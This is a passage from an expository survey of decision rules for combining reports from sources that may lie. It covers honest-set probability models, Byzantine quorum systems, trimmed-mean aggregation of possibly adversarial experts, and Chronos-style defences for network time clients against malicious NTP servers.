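Wang and colleagues therefore try several shortcuts. The simplest starts with the set of all sources and repeatedly adds the most probable honest set that shares a source with every set already chosen. In the example above, it adds {1, 2}, rejects {0}, and then adds {2}, reaching the optimal guarantee of 0.6. But an early choice can commit it to a bad result. If {0} has probability 0.35, {1} has 0.33 and {1, 2} has 0.32, it picks {0} first and ends with a guarantee of 0.35, although following source 1 would give 0.65.

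A more cautious version adds a set only when all the larger sets containing it are already in the collection. This avoids early commitments but can miss a valuable small set. In the first example, it adds {1, 2} and then {0, 1}, which rules out {2} and leaves the guarantee at 0.5. A compromise scores each candidate by the average probability of all the new sets it would add. All three methods find the best rule when the distribution is monotonic.

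The last shortcut is a local search that starts from a complete rule, such as majority vote. Each swap adds an honest set that the rule does not protect, drops every set that shares no source with it, and adds the complements of the dropped sets. The search always makes the swap that improves the rule most, and it stops when no swap helps. Starting from majority vote in the first example, it adds {2}, drops {0, 1} and reaches 0.6. In other cases it can get stuck, because reaching a better rule may require several swaps at once.

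Wang and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with 3 to 11 sources, drawing the probabilities of the honest sets at random and varying the average probability of honesty from 0.4 to 0.8. Local search generally did best. Following the most probable honest set did somewhat worse than the other shortcuts, and majority vote did worst because it doesn't use the probabilities. The differences shrank as honesty became more common, since large honest sets are then more probable and most sensible rules protect those.

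When each source was as likely to be dishonest as honest, adding sources lowered the guarantees. A good rule can do better when a few of the possible sets of honest sources are unusually probable, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that this advantage shrinks as the number of possible sets grows.

The ranking may differ for real attacks, because accounts that have the same owner or were exposed in the same password leak become dishonest in groups, a pattern that random probabilities lack. If the groups are known, as with the six accounts, following the most probable honest set can already be optimal.

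### When a random choice does better

When a decision-maker has no reason to distinguish one source from another, honest sets of the same size are equally likely. For this case, Wang and colleagues find the best deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same reports. With n sources, for each set size below n/2, the rule protects either no sets of that size or exactly those that contain one designated source. Once it protects sets of one size, it can do the same for every larger size, so the designer has to compare only about n/2 rules.

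They illustrate this with eleven sources. The probability that all are honest is 0.12. Each of the eleven sets of ten sources has probability 0.05 of being exactly the honest set, and each of the 330 sets of four has probability 0.001. These probabilities add up to 0.12 + 0.55 + 0.33 = 1. Such a distribution might describe an attacker who usually controls at most one account but sometimes controls seven together.

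A deterministic rule can protect the sets of ten and eleven, which share a source with every other set in the example. It can't protect all the sets of four, because many pairs of them have no source in common. A theorem of Erdős, Ko and Rado limits it to 120 of the 330, the number that include one designated source. Its guarantee is therefore at most 0.12 + 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.79. Majority vote protects none of the sets of four and guarantees only 0.67.

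A rule that chooses at random among all options with at least four supporters does better. If ten or eleven sources are honest, only the correct option has that many supporters. If four are honest, the seven dishonest sources can give at most one wrong option four supporters, since two would need eight. The rule is then right with probability at least one half, which gives a total guarantee of 0.12 + 0.55 + 0.165 = 0.835. (Wang and colleagues print 0.5 instead of 0.05 in one term of this sum, but their total is correct.)

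No other rule can improve on 0.835 here. If four sources report A and four others report B, the probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B add up to at most 1, so any rule is right at most half the time, on average, across the sets of four.

The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot predict the draw and have only one chance. If a criminal controls seven sources and can submit the same malware five times, with a new draw each time, the malware gets through at least once with probability 0.97. To prevent this, the store would have to keep the result of the first draw.

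### Where the probabilities could come from

Wang and colleagues leave open how to obtain a distribution over honest sets, but they suggest looking for clusters of attackers, modeling attackers' behavior with game theory, or assuming that honesty depends on the state of a shared environment. Some such model is necessary because a full distribution for eleven sources has 2,047 independent probabilities, too many for any store to estimate separately from its experience.

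A model with a shared environment needs only a few probabilities. Suppose a store's password file is safe with probability 0.8. Each account is honest with probability 0.95 if the file is safe and 0.2 if thieves have it. Each account is still honest with probability 0.8 overall, but a majority of three has a guarantee of 0.815, compared with 0.896 if the accounts were independent. A majority of eleven has a guarantee of 0.802, compared with 0.988. Extra accounts barely help because one theft affects them all.

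Bai and colleagues' result about estimates that are right on average does not apply to this example, because it requires the true values to vary independently. An estimate of 0.8 is right on average for every account in this store, but the true values all fall together when thieves get the file. A designer who relies on the individual estimates will therefore overestimate how well the rule performs.

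*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* proves that, even when judging one source at a time, no model can meet all the requirements it sets. One requirement is that each new opinion about a user should reduce the uncertainty about that user. The main proof contradicts this by combining many second-hand opinions that are each informative but cancel one another out, leaving the decision-maker as uncertain as at the start. Accepting that conflicting opinions can increase uncertainty would avoid the contradiction, but the paper defends the requirement because it uses "uncertainty" to mean a lack of observations, and new opinions add observations. It conjectures that models good enough for practical purposes still exist.

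Those results concern the trustworthiness of individual users. Even perfect estimates for individuals would not be enough here, because every row of the first table is compatible with an honesty probability of 0.8 for each of three accounts. A store needs separate evidence that accounts are controlled together, such as shared devices or payment details, and a careful attacker will try to hide that evidence.

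If the estimated probabilities are wrong, and correcting them would move a total probability of δ from some honest sets to others, the guarantee of any given rule changes by at most δ. The rule that is optimal for the estimated distribution has a true guarantee at most 2δ below that of the best rule. With δ = 0.05, a calculated guarantee of 0.90 means a true guarantee of at least 0.85. The actual loss can be much smaller than the limit. For three accounts, replacing independence with the password theft requires a δ of 0.27 but lowers the majority vote's guarantee by only 0.081.

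This limit holds only if the true distribution stays the same after the attacker learns the rule. A thief who can choose which accounts to steal will steal the ones that decide the outcome. If the store follows account 0 because it is honest with probability 0.8, account 0 becomes the best one to steal, and its probability of being honest may no longer be 0.8. The probabilities of the honest sets then depend on the rule, just as the reports do.

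### Listing what may fail

A designer can avoid this problem by specifying what attackers might control without saying how likely it is. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) does this for data copied across several servers. The designer lists sets of servers that may fail together and assumes that at least one listed set contains all the faulty servers. The guarantee holds whichever of these sets the attacker chooses. Malkhi and Reiter wanted to account for correlated attacks, in which an intruder might capture several servers in one building or break into all those that run the same software.

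The condition from the previous section applies unchanged to a single decision-maker who receives every report. Two honest sets share a source exactly when the two sets of remaining sources do not together contain all the sources. A rule can therefore cope with every set on the list if no two listed sets together contain all the sources.

Malkhi and Reiter need a stricter condition, that no four listed sets together contain all the servers. A program that writes new data cannot wait for every server, because a silent one may be faulty or just slow, so the update may miss one listed set. A program that later reads the data may miss a second set, and the servers in a third may lie. The remaining servers return the new value, but the reading program can rely on it only if those servers cannot all be faulty, so they must not fit inside a fourth listed set.

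If the data are digitally signed, faulty servers can withhold an update but cannot forge one. One honest server with the latest version is then enough, and the condition applies to three sets instead of four. When the list contains every set of f servers, these conditions require more than 4f servers without signatures and more than 3f with them. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) notes that the condition generalises to any number of sets, two or more.

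A list can allow for much larger failures than a limit on the number of faulty servers can. Suppose one data centre has 60 servers and four others have 10 each, and at most one centre fails at a time. A limit would have to allow for 60 faulty servers, which would require more than 240 servers in total. But no four of the five centres contain all 100 servers, so a list of the five centres meets the condition. Each read or write can use one server from each of four centres. Malkhi and Reiter treat each centre as a single element, much as the earlier rule counted four accounts with one owner as a single source.

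*Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (2025) lets each participant draw up its own list and gives a condition under which these lists are compatible.

The guarantee no longer holds if none of the listed sets contains all the faulty servers. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, criticise the common version of this approach, which allows any f machines to fail but guarantees nothing if more do. They calculate that Raft, a popular protocol for machines that may crash but don't lie, works correctly 99.97% of the time with three machines that each fail with probability 1%. Nine machines that each fail with probability 8% are equally reliable and may cost less.

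They also show that counting how many failures a system tolerates can hide useful choices. A well-known protocol against Byzantine faults tolerates one faulty machine whether it runs on four machines or five. But with a failure probability of 1%, adding the fifth machine makes inconsistent results at least 42 times less likely and stalls about two thirds more likely.

Frank and colleagues emphasise that failures are often correlated, for example when someone discovers a flaw in security hardware that many machines share, but their calculations assume independence. Their case for using probabilities is stronger for accidents than for attacks. Data centres have detailed records of how often disks fail, but for attacks they rely on threat analyses and on judgments such as greater trust in a long-standing business partner. An attacker who reads those judgments can target the partner.

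A designer can use a list to choose the rule, then check the rule by adding up the probabilities of all the failures the list leaves out. Repeating this check with several plausible distributions shows how much the result depends on guesses about the attacker.

Publishing a list also shows attackers which combinations of servers to capture. Malkhi and Reiter offer a version in which programs read data without knowing the list, by taking the value that most servers return. To withstand ten faulty servers, it needs at least 50 servers instead of 41, and the busiest server must take part in at least half of all operations. They admit that hiding the list may not be secure in any formal sense, and hiding it does not protect against an attacker who already knows it.

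## Averaging experts who may be dishonest or honestly wrong

Suppose ten analysts each judge whether a new app is malware, and a criminal may have bribed up to two of them. Seven report a high risk and three a low one, so at least five of the seven and at least one of the three are honest. Wang and colleagues assume in their proofs that honest sources never err, which would make this split impossible. If honest analysts can make mistakes, the split is unremarkable and all ten may be honest, so disagreement no longer proves that someone is lying. Knowing exactly who is honest doesn't settle the answer either, because the honest analysts may disagree.

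Guo and Kong (2025) study this problem in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* for a question with two possible answers, or states, which are 1 (here, malware) and 0 (safe). State 1 has a known probability μ before anyone reports. Each of n experts receives a private signal, "high" or "low", and honest experts report it truthfully. Every honest expert has the same probability a of reporting "high" in state 1, and the same lower probability b of doing so in state 0. Their errors may be correlated in any way, for example because several analysts use the same scanner.

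The other k experts, a share γ = k/n, are attackers. They know the true state, see every honest report and collude. The decision-maker sees only x, the number of "high" reports, and turns it into a forecast between 0 and 1.

The model separately limits the rate of honest errors and the number of dishonest experts. Research on crowdsourcing, in which many strangers label data online, draws a similar line. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) separates workers' skill from their intention and uses the behavior of malicious workers to improve accuracy, which is risky against an adaptive attacker. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) looks for annotators who depart from a statistical model in which honest annotators' errors are independent given the correct label. Such methods need answers to many similar tasks,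 whereas Guo and Kong's decision-maker has one question and no track record to consult.

### Regret as the yardstick

An obvious way to compare rules is by their worst-case loss. If the experts' accuracy is unknown, this does not work, because the worst case is that they know nothing. No rule can then beat a guess, so a rule that ignores every expert looks as good as any other. Guo and Kong therefore look for the rule f that minimizes the largest possible value of

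(expected loss of f) − (expected loss of the benchmark),

where the maximum covers every correlation among honest errors and every attack. The benchmark is a decision-maker who knows how the honest reports relate to the true state and sees only those reports. If the honest experts know nothing, the benchmark does badly too, so the case no longer hides the differences between rules.

The objection to worst-case loss is weaker when the designer knows how accurate a single expert is. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues study the same model without attackers in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*. They prove that worst-case loss then does select a rule, which is to follow one expert chosen at random. In the worst case, all the experts make the same mistakes, so asking many is no better than asking one. With enough experts, the same rule also minimizes regret.

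Majority vote can do far worse than following one expert chosen at random. Suppose 101 honest experts are each right 51% of the time. In state 1, 50 of them report "high" with probability 0.97, and all 101 do with probability 0.03. In state 0, 51 report "high" with probability 0.97, and none do with probability 0.03. The majority is wrong 97% of the time, while someone who knew this pattern could always tell the state from the number of "high" reports.

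This pattern is contrived, and the conclusion can reverse when errors are independent. Huang, Xia and Kong study experts with independent signals who sometimes choose the worse option by chance in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*. They find that majority vote minimizes worst-case regret when the experts are erratic enough. So the best rule depends on what the designer assumes about correlation, even when every expert is honest.

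### Why trimming is optimal

Guo and Kong first measure loss as the absolute difference between the forecast and the true state. They prove that the best rule is then the trimmed mean, provided that there are not too many attackers. Counting "high" as 1 and "low" as 0, the forecast is

- 0 if x is at most k,
- (x − k)/(n − 2k) if x is between k and n − k,
- 1 if x is at least n − k.

With ten analysts, two attackers and seven "high" reports, the rule drops two reports of each kind. Five "high" reports and one "low" remain, so the forecast is 5/6. A store that has to make a yes-or-no decision can follow one of the six remaining reports at random, so that it blocks the app with probability 5/6. This has the same expected loss as the forecast.

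An example shows why no rule can do better. Suppose half of all apps are malware, and honest analysts judge both malware and safe apps correctly 80% of the time (μ = 0.5, a = 0.8, b = 0.2). On average, 6.4 of the eight honest analysts report "high" for malware, and 1.6 do for a safe app. The following pattern has these averages.

| True state | Honest "high" reports | Attackers report | Total x | Probability |
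|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 8 | low | 8 | 0.733 |
| Malware | 2 | low | 2 | 0.267 |
| Safe | 6 | high | 8 | 0.267 |
| Safe | 0 | high | 2 | 0.733 |

In either state, the decision-maker sees a total of eight or two. The best response is to forecast 1 after eight and 0 after two, which is wrong with probability 0.267. The benchmark is never wrong, because the honest count alone reveals the state. Every rule therefore has a worst-case regret of at least 0.267.

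The trimmed mean never does worse than this. If the app is malware, the attackers do best to report "low", so x is the number of honest "high" reports and cannot exceed eight. The forecast is then at least (x − 2)/6, so its average is at least (6.4 − 2)/6 = 0.733, no matter how the honest experts' errors are correlated. If the app is safe, the same reasoning shows that the average forecast is at most 0.267. Because this argument limits the loss itself, the trimmed mean also has the smallest worst-case loss here.

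In general, if e is the probability that a single honest expert is wrong, the regret is

e(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ), or equivalently e + eγ/(1 − 2γ).

The second term is the regret that attackers add, which grows almost in proportion to their share while that share is small. The number of experts does not appear because the model fixes only the average number of honest errors and lets them occur together. Without attackers the regret is e, so the guarantee for a hundred experts is no better than for one. Condorcet's theorem gives a stronger guarantee because it assumes independent errors.

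The proof requires γ to stay below the smallest of four expressions in μ, a and b. This amounts to requiring that the regret not exceed the smaller of μ and 1 − μ, which is what the decision-maker would lose by always giving the more common answer. In the example, the limit on γ is 37.5%. If honest analysts are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to one sixth, the same as for the randomly drawn panels described earlier. Guo and Kong note that above the limit, the best rule ignores the reports.

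The designer also has to know k. The next table shows the calculated worst-case regret in the example, with two attackers among ten analysts, for different numbers of reports dropped from each end.

| Reports dropped at each end | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.320 |
| 4 (majority vote, with ties split) | 0.360 |

Guo and Kong conclude that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the estimate of k. But their formula has a sign reversed and would give the plain average a negative regret in this example.

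The paper extends the random version of the rule to more than two answers. With three attackers and reports of 10 for L, 5 for M and 2 for H, the rule drops up to three reports for each answer and follows one of the remaining nine at random, so it chooses L with probability 7/9 and M with probability 2/9. The regret the paper states for this extension is too low. For three equally likely answers, honest experts who are right 80% of the time and one attacker among ten experts, its formula gives 0.114. But if all the honest errors and the attacker's report go to the same wrong answer, the regret is 0.225, the same as with two answers.

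### Squared loss and more cautious forecasts

Absolute loss favors extreme forecasts. In the worst case above, a total of eight "high" reports means that the app is malware with probability 0.733. A forecast of y then has an expected absolute loss of 0.733(1 − y) + 0.267y, which is smallest at y = 1. Squared loss penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one, and the best forecast under it is 0.733.

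The rule that Guo and Kong derive for squared loss therefore has the same shape as the trimmed mean but stops short of 0 and 1. For x up to k, the forecast is

μ(1 − γ)(1 − a) / [μ(1 − γ)(1 − a) + (1 − μ)(1 − 2γ − (1 − γ)b)],

and for x from n − k upwards it is

μ((1 − γ)a − γ) / [μ((1 − γ)a − γ) + (1 − μ)(1 − γ)b].

Between these points the forecast rises in a straight line. The two values are the probabilities of state 1 that the worst case implies for a low total and a high total. In the example they are 0.267 and 0.733, and seven "high" reports give a forecast of 0.66 instead of 0.83.

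The regret again depends on the share of attackers, not on the number of experts. Attackers contribute at most order γ/(1 − 2γ)², compared with γ/(1 − 2γ) for absolute loss. The formulas give these values for the analysts in the example.

| Share of attackers | Regret, absolute loss | Regret, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.174 |
| 20% | 0.267 | 0.196 |
| 30% | 0.350 | 0.228 |
| 37.5% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

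The columns use different scales, so the smaller numbers on the right do not mean the second rule is safer. In the last row, neither rule does better than ignoring the analysts and forecasting one half.

Guo and Kong state that the squared-loss rule is optimal as long as γ is at most the smaller of a/(1 + a) and (1 − b)/(2 − b). This condition is too loose. In the example it allows an attacker share of up to 44%, but above 37.5% the formula's forecast falls as more analysts report "high". With four attackers among ten, the forecast is 0.6 after four or fewer "high" reports and 0.4 after six or more. The attackers can exploit this by telling the truth, as source 2 did against the reversed rule at the start, and the regret reaches 0.36. The proof requires a forecast that never falls as x rises, so γ must be at most (a − b)/(1 + a − b).

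The squared-loss rule also requires more knowledge than the trimmed mean, because the designer must know μ, a and b. The trimmed mean uses only n and k, although checking its limit requires some idea of the experts' accuracy. Under squared loss, even without attackers, the best forecast is always μ if the designer knows only μ, and always one half if the designer knows none of the three.

The squared-loss problem is harder to solve without attackers. Guo and Kong find no simple formula for the best rule in that case, but they give a fast algorithm that approximates it as closely as desired. With attackers, the decision-maker can see the same total in both states while the benchmark, which uses the honest count, still identifies the true one, so the worst case is easy to find. Without attackers, the benchmark uses the same total as the decision-maker, so a pattern that makes the decision-maker's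 forecast less accurate may do the same to the benchmark's.

### A test with image classifiers

Guo and Kong tested the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 100 models of the same design, each on 20,000 images drawn at random from the 50,000 training images. Each model predicted whether an image belonged to one chosen class, such as cats. Guo and Kong then added attackers to the 100 honest models. Every attacker contradicted the honest majority in one version of the test and answered at random in the other. The benchmark was a model trained on all 50,000 images.

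When the attackers contradicted the majority, the squared-loss rule had the lowest regret under squared loss, and majority vote's was nearly as low. The plain average did well against a few attackers but got worse quickly as their number grew. When a few attackers answered at random, the plain average beat the squared-loss rule, because that rule is designed to protect against a more harmful attack.

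The benchmark was about 98% accurate, while majority vote and the random version of the trimmed mean were both about 96% accurate. Following a random model without trimming did much worse. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because only a tenth of the images belong to any one class, so always answering "no" would be 90% accurate.

Majority vote's strong performance is consistent with the theory. The individual models were right roughly 85% to 90% of the time, and their errors were far from the worst possible pattern. Any two models shared about 8,000 training images on average, which makes some common mistakes likely, but nothing arranged those mistakes to defeat a majority. The experiment therefore shows that trimming does little harm when errors are fairly ordinary, but it does not test the guarantee under the correlated errors that make trimming necessary.

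### When experts report probabilities

Asking experts for a probability instead of "high" or "low" can reveal more about how much they know, but it can also let a single attacker ruin the forecast. Guo and Kong consider honest experts who either know the true state or know only that both states are equally likely. Suppose one honest expert knows the state and reports 1 or 0, while the other honest experts report one half. An attacker reports the opposite of the informed expert. The decision-maker sees one 0, one 1 and the rest one half whichever state is true, so no forecast does better than one half. The benchmark follows the informed expert and makes no mistakes, so the regret is 1/4 under squared loss.

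Adding uninformed honest experts does not help, and trimming discards the informed expert along with the attacker. With m possible answers, m − 1 attackers are enough for this attack, since each can claim to be certain of a different wrong answer. The attack does not apply to the earlier theorems because they assume that all honest experts are equally accurate, so no single report matters much more than the others.

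The damage is large even when honest experts' signals are independent given the true state. For two such experts, *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a simple rule with a regret below 0.0226, close to the proven minimum of about 0.0225. One attacker raises the minimum to 0.25, about eleven times as high. The contrast is smaller in large groups, where the regret approaches 0.25 even if everyone is honest, as Guo and Kong point out.

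If correlations are unrestricted, reports can be useless even when every expert is honest. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, give an example in which two experts each see a separate fair coin toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. Each expert can only report a probability of one half, but their observations together reveal the answer. Every rule has a regret of at least 1/4 when compared with someone who sees both coins. The regret in this example could be zero against a benchmark based only on the reports, as in Guo and Kong's model, because the reports contain no information.

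Song and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an extra signal is never worth more to a decision-maker who already has others. If n experts report medians, the best rule then puts a weight of 1/n on their average and the rest on the midpoint of the possible range. For ten experts whose medians average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast is only 0.53. If the experts instead report ranges that they believe contain the outcome with 80% probability, the best rule ignores them entirely.

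These results assume truthful experts, and the added condition would not stop the attack on probability reports. One informed expert among uninformed ones satisfies the condition, because that expert's signal is equally valuable no matter how many of the others the decision-maker has heard. To protect against even one attacker, a designer therefore has to limit how much any one honest expert can know that the rest do not.

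## Setting a clock from time servers that may lie

Most computers set their clocks by asking other computers for the time, using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which dates from the 1980s. An honest time server can be slightly wrong, like the analysts in the previous section, but NTP can calculate a maximum error for each answer. The computer setting its clock, called the client, uses this to turn each answer into an interval that should contain the true time. It then looks for a large group of servers whose intervals overlap.

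*A Devil of a Time* (Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira, 2021) reports that an attacker who shifts a computer's clock by minutes can interfere with some login systems, and one who shifts it by years can undermine the certificates that identify websites.

### Turning answers into intervals

The client notes when it sends a request (T1) and when the reply arrives (T4). The server notes when it receives the request (T2) and when it replies (T3). The client estimates the offset, which is how far the server's clock is ahead of its own, as

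½((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)).

Suppose the server's clock is 5 milliseconds ahead and messages take 20 milliseconds each way. The client sends its request at 100 on its own clock. The server's clock reads 125 when the request arrives and 126 when the reply leaves, and the client receives the reply at 141. The estimated offset is ½(25 − 15) = 5, which is correct. If the request had taken 30 milliseconds and the reply 10, the estimate would have been 15, because the formula assumes that both journeys take equally long. The error from unequal journeys cannot exceed half the round trip, which is 20 milliseconds here. To this limit, NTP adds an allowance for errors between the server and its own reference clock, and for drift since the measurement. The server's correctness interval is the estimate plus or minus this total.

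An attacker on the network can mislead the client by delaying the server's reply, even if the traffic is encrypted. A delay of 100 milliseconds shifts the estimated offset by 50 milliseconds. It also lengthens the round trip, so the interval extends 50 milliseconds further on each side of the estimate and still contains the true offset. An attacker who controls the server, however, can report any interval.

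### Finding the servers that agree

Keith Marzullo devised the basic algorithm in his 1984 doctoral dissertation. It finds the points shared by the largest number of correctness intervals, then returns the smallest interval containing those points. NTP classifies a server as a truechimer if its correctness interval overlaps the returned interval and as a falseticker if it does not.

Suppose four servers report the intervals [−2, 2], [−1, 3], [0, 4] and [9, 11] for a clock's offset in milliseconds, and at most one of them lies. The true offset must be in at least three of the intervals, so it is between 0 and 2, and the fourth server is lying.

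If the liar reports [2, 4] instead, the points in at least three intervals run from 0 to 3. This region still contains the true time, but its midpoint has moved from 1 to 1.5. All four intervals now contain the point 2, so nothing in the reports shows who lied. One liar cannot push the midpoint any higher, because every point in the region must also be in at least two honest intervals, and no two of those extend beyond 3.

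If at most f of n servers lie and f is less than half of n, the points covered by at least n − f intervals include the true time, and each of these points is in at least one honest server's interval. Checking for consistency therefore limits what an attacker can do, but it doesn't identify the attacker.

This guarantee requires a fixed f. NTP instead looks for the smallest number of falsetickers that could explain the reports. The University of Delaware's *Clock Select Algorithm* describes a search that first assumes there are no falsetickers and looks for an interval common to all servers. If there is no such interval, the search allows one falseticker, then two, and fails when the number reaches half the servers. A liar can exploit this by reporting [1.9, 4]. All four intervals then overlap between 1.9 and 2, so the search stops there, even if the true offset is 0.5. The code in the official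 standard, part of which appears in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2020), also counts the intervals' midpoints, so its result can differ here.

NTP uses the region only to select truechimers and then combines the midpoints of their intervals. In the example, a plain average of the midpoints is 1 when the liar reports [9, 11] and 1.5 when it reports [2, 4]. The liar can do more damage with a wide interval. If it reports [1.9, 40.1], its interval still overlaps the others, and its midpoint of 21 raises the average to 6. NTP limits this attack by ignoring servers whose intervals extend too far from the midpoint, by default 1.5 seconds or more. Later steps can drop outlying midpoints and weight the rest.

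Mills (2010) writes in the standard, *NTPv4 Specification*, that the algorithms defend against "evil cliques of Byzantine traitors", but also that they were "not necessarily designed to defeat determined intruders".

### When most of the servers are malicious

If three of the four servers report [9, 11], NTP accepts those three and rejects the honest one. Deutsch, Rozen Schiff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Preventing (Network) Time Travel with Chronos* that no client can resist an attacker who controls a majority of all the servers available to it. As before, no rule can protect two honest sets that share no source, so a client's safety depends on which servers it asks.

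Many clients get their servers from the NTP Pool, a directory of thousands of servers run by volunteers. The pool usually gives a client at most four addresses at a time. If one-seventh of the servers were malicious and a client drew four at random every hour, at least three of the four would be malicious in about 1% of draws, or about once every four days.

Perry and colleagues found that an attacker might need to control far fewer than one-seventh of the servers. Most servers in the pool set their clocks from other servers, so whoever controls a popular server can influence many others. The researchers queried each server eight times an hour, over several months in 2019 and 2020, to see which server it was currently following. For roughly 40% of the pool's 2,810 servers in Europe, most of the observed time sources belonged to a single group of 50 servers. In North America, a group of 44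 servers made up most of the observed sources for 40% of 915 servers. One server in Germany was a source for 27% of all German servers. These figures may understate the problem, since a server reports only one source at a time.

The pool's monitor checks servers about every 12 minutes and removes those more than three seconds off. But in tests with the researchers' own servers, around 20% or more of the clients kept using a server for hours after its removal.

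Adding new servers is easier still. Anyone could register one with an internet address and an email address, and Perry and colleagues registered dozens. An owner also sets the server's "netspeed", which determines how often the pool recommends it, and can raise this to 1,000 times the default. They calculated that tens of such servers could supply most of the addresses that an average client receives in Canada or the United Kingdom. This is a Sybil attack, and the monitor does little to stop it, because a malicious server can send the correct time to the monitor and a false time to everyone else.

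More recent measurements suggest that the pool is still vulnerable. *On Borrowed Time* (2026) finds that only 19.7% of the pool's active servers are fully independent, and that ten or fewer malicious servers could capture most pool traffic in 90% of countries.

### Sampling servers at random

Deutsch and colleagues propose a client called Chronos, which collects a list of several hundred servers and queries a few at random each time it updates its clock. With their recommended settings, it works as follows.

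1. Ask 15 servers chosen at random from a list of 500.
2. Drop the five lowest and five highest answers, as in a trimmed mean.
3. Check that the remaining five lie within 50 milliseconds of each other, and that their average is within 100 milliseconds of the client's own clock.
4. If both checks succeed, set the clock to the average. Otherwise draw a new sample.
5. After repeated failures, enter "panic mode": ask all 500 servers, drop the lowest and highest thirds, and use the average of the rest.

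The 50 milliseconds in the third step allow honest servers to be up to 25 milliseconds off in either direction. The 100 milliseconds consist of those 50 plus another 50 for drift in the client's clock since the last update.

An attacker who controls nine or fewer of the 15 servers cannot move the clock far. At least six answers are honest, and the client drops the five lowest and five highest. If an honest answer remains, the malicious ones must be within 50 milliseconds of it to pass the check. If none remains, the six or more honest answers must have been dropped from both ends, so every remaining answer falls between honest ones.

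An attacker with ten servers can supply all five remaining answers. Those answers must still agree with the client's clock to within 100 milliseconds, so one success moves the clock by at most that much. The next honest sample would move it back, so a larger shift requires several successes in a row.

Deutsch and colleagues calculate that an attacker who controls one-seventh of the server list needs at least 22 years, on average, to shift a client's clock by 100 milliseconds if the client updates once an hour. This is roughly the average wait for a single sample to include at least ten malicious servers. The wait depends heavily on the attacker's share, as shown by the following figures, calculated with the paper's binomial formula.

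| Malicious share of the list | Chance of ten or more in a sample of 15 | Average wait, with hourly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 in a million | 610 years |
| One-seventh | 5 in a million | 21 years |
| 20% | 113 in a million | 1 year |
| 25% | 795 in a million | 7 weeks |
| One-third | 0.9% | 5 days |
| 40% | 3.4% | 30 hours |

The waits are for a successful attack on one particular client. If a million clients used Chronos and one-seventh of the servers on their lists were malicious, an attacker willing to hit any of them could shift about five clocks every hour. Each shift would be small, though, and two successes in a row against the same client would take about four million years on average.

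With random sampling, the client doesn't need to assume that each source's honesty is independent, an assumption that caused trouble in earlier cases. The client draws the sample after the attacker has chosen his servers, so the number of malicious servers in it depends only on their share of the list, even if one person controls them all. The attacker must not be able to predict the draw, so the client needs random numbers as secure as those used for encryption keys.

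Dependence between servers still matters because it can increase the malicious share. If the 50 popular European servers could corrupt 40% of a client's list, the expected wait would fall from decades to 30 hours. The one-seventh allowance must also cover honest servers with inaccurate clocks, which the analysis counts as malicious. In tests by Deutsch and colleagues, removing 6.6% of the answers was enough to bring the rest within 50 milliseconds of each other. If the removed answers all came from honest servers, the allowance would leave less than 8% of the list for attackers.

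Panic mode is safe only while the malicious share stays below one-third, because it doesn't check the result against the client's clock. Suppose 200 of the 500 servers are malicious and all report a time one hour ahead. Dropping the highest and lowest thirds leaves about 33 malicious answers among 166, which moves the average by 12 minutes, and a bigger lie would move it further. The attacker can trigger panic mode whenever three samples in a row each contain at least six malicious servers, which would happen in about a fifth of all updates. If only one-seventh of the servers were malicious, three such samples in a row would take 57 years on average to occur.

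Asking all 500 servers every time would give a guarantee that is certain as long as fewer than one-third of them lie. Sampling gives up that certainty in exchange for far fewer queries. This isn't worthwhile with a short list, and Schapira (2018) recommends asking every server when there are only about three. Dropping the highest and lowest of three answers leaves the median, which is safe against one liar.

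### The cost in queries and the move to a watchdog

Chronos doesn't necessarily send more queries than an ordinary NTP client. An ordinary client may query four to seven servers about eight times each per update, which takes 32 to 56 queries. Chronos queries 15 servers once each, and sends at most 45 queries before it enters panic mode.

However, Chronos would shift the load to different servers. The pool sends more clients to servers with a higher netspeed, while Chronos samples every server on its list equally often. Perry and colleagues estimate that if all clients switched to Chronos, servers with the default netspeed would receive 200 to 300 times as many queries. Changing servers frequently would also make the clock less steady.

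They therefore propose keeping ordinary NTP and using Chronos as a watchdog that takes over only when the two disagree by too much. The watchdog would draw its servers from a separate, manually vetted list called Ananke, whose members take the time directly from a reference clock such as an atomic clock. If the list has 200 servers, one-seventh of them are malicious, and the watchdog samples 12 every ten hours, an attacker would need an expected 26 years to shift a clock by 1.1 seconds. The limit is looser than 100 milliseconds because the watchdog has to allow for the client's clock drifting further in ten hours.

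Khronos, the later form of Chronos, also works as a watchdog. Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, recommend running it about once every ten NTP updates. Over ten updates, an NTP client that asks four servers each time makes at least 40 queries, and Khronos normally adds 15. Rebuilding the list of servers every two weeks takes about 125 DNS queries, or fewer than ten a day. By default, Khronos takes control of the clock when its estimate differs from NTP's by more than 30 milliseconds, so it leaves smaller shifts uncorrected.

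Rozen-Schiff and colleagues repeat the estimate that an attacker with one-seventh of a list of 500 servers would need more than 20 years. The calculation doesn't measure how hard it is to get that share. Khronos normally builds the list from the public pool, where one person can register many servers. Khronos spreads its choices across regions and lets users add servers by hand, but it doesn't require the vetting that Perry and colleagues consider necessary.

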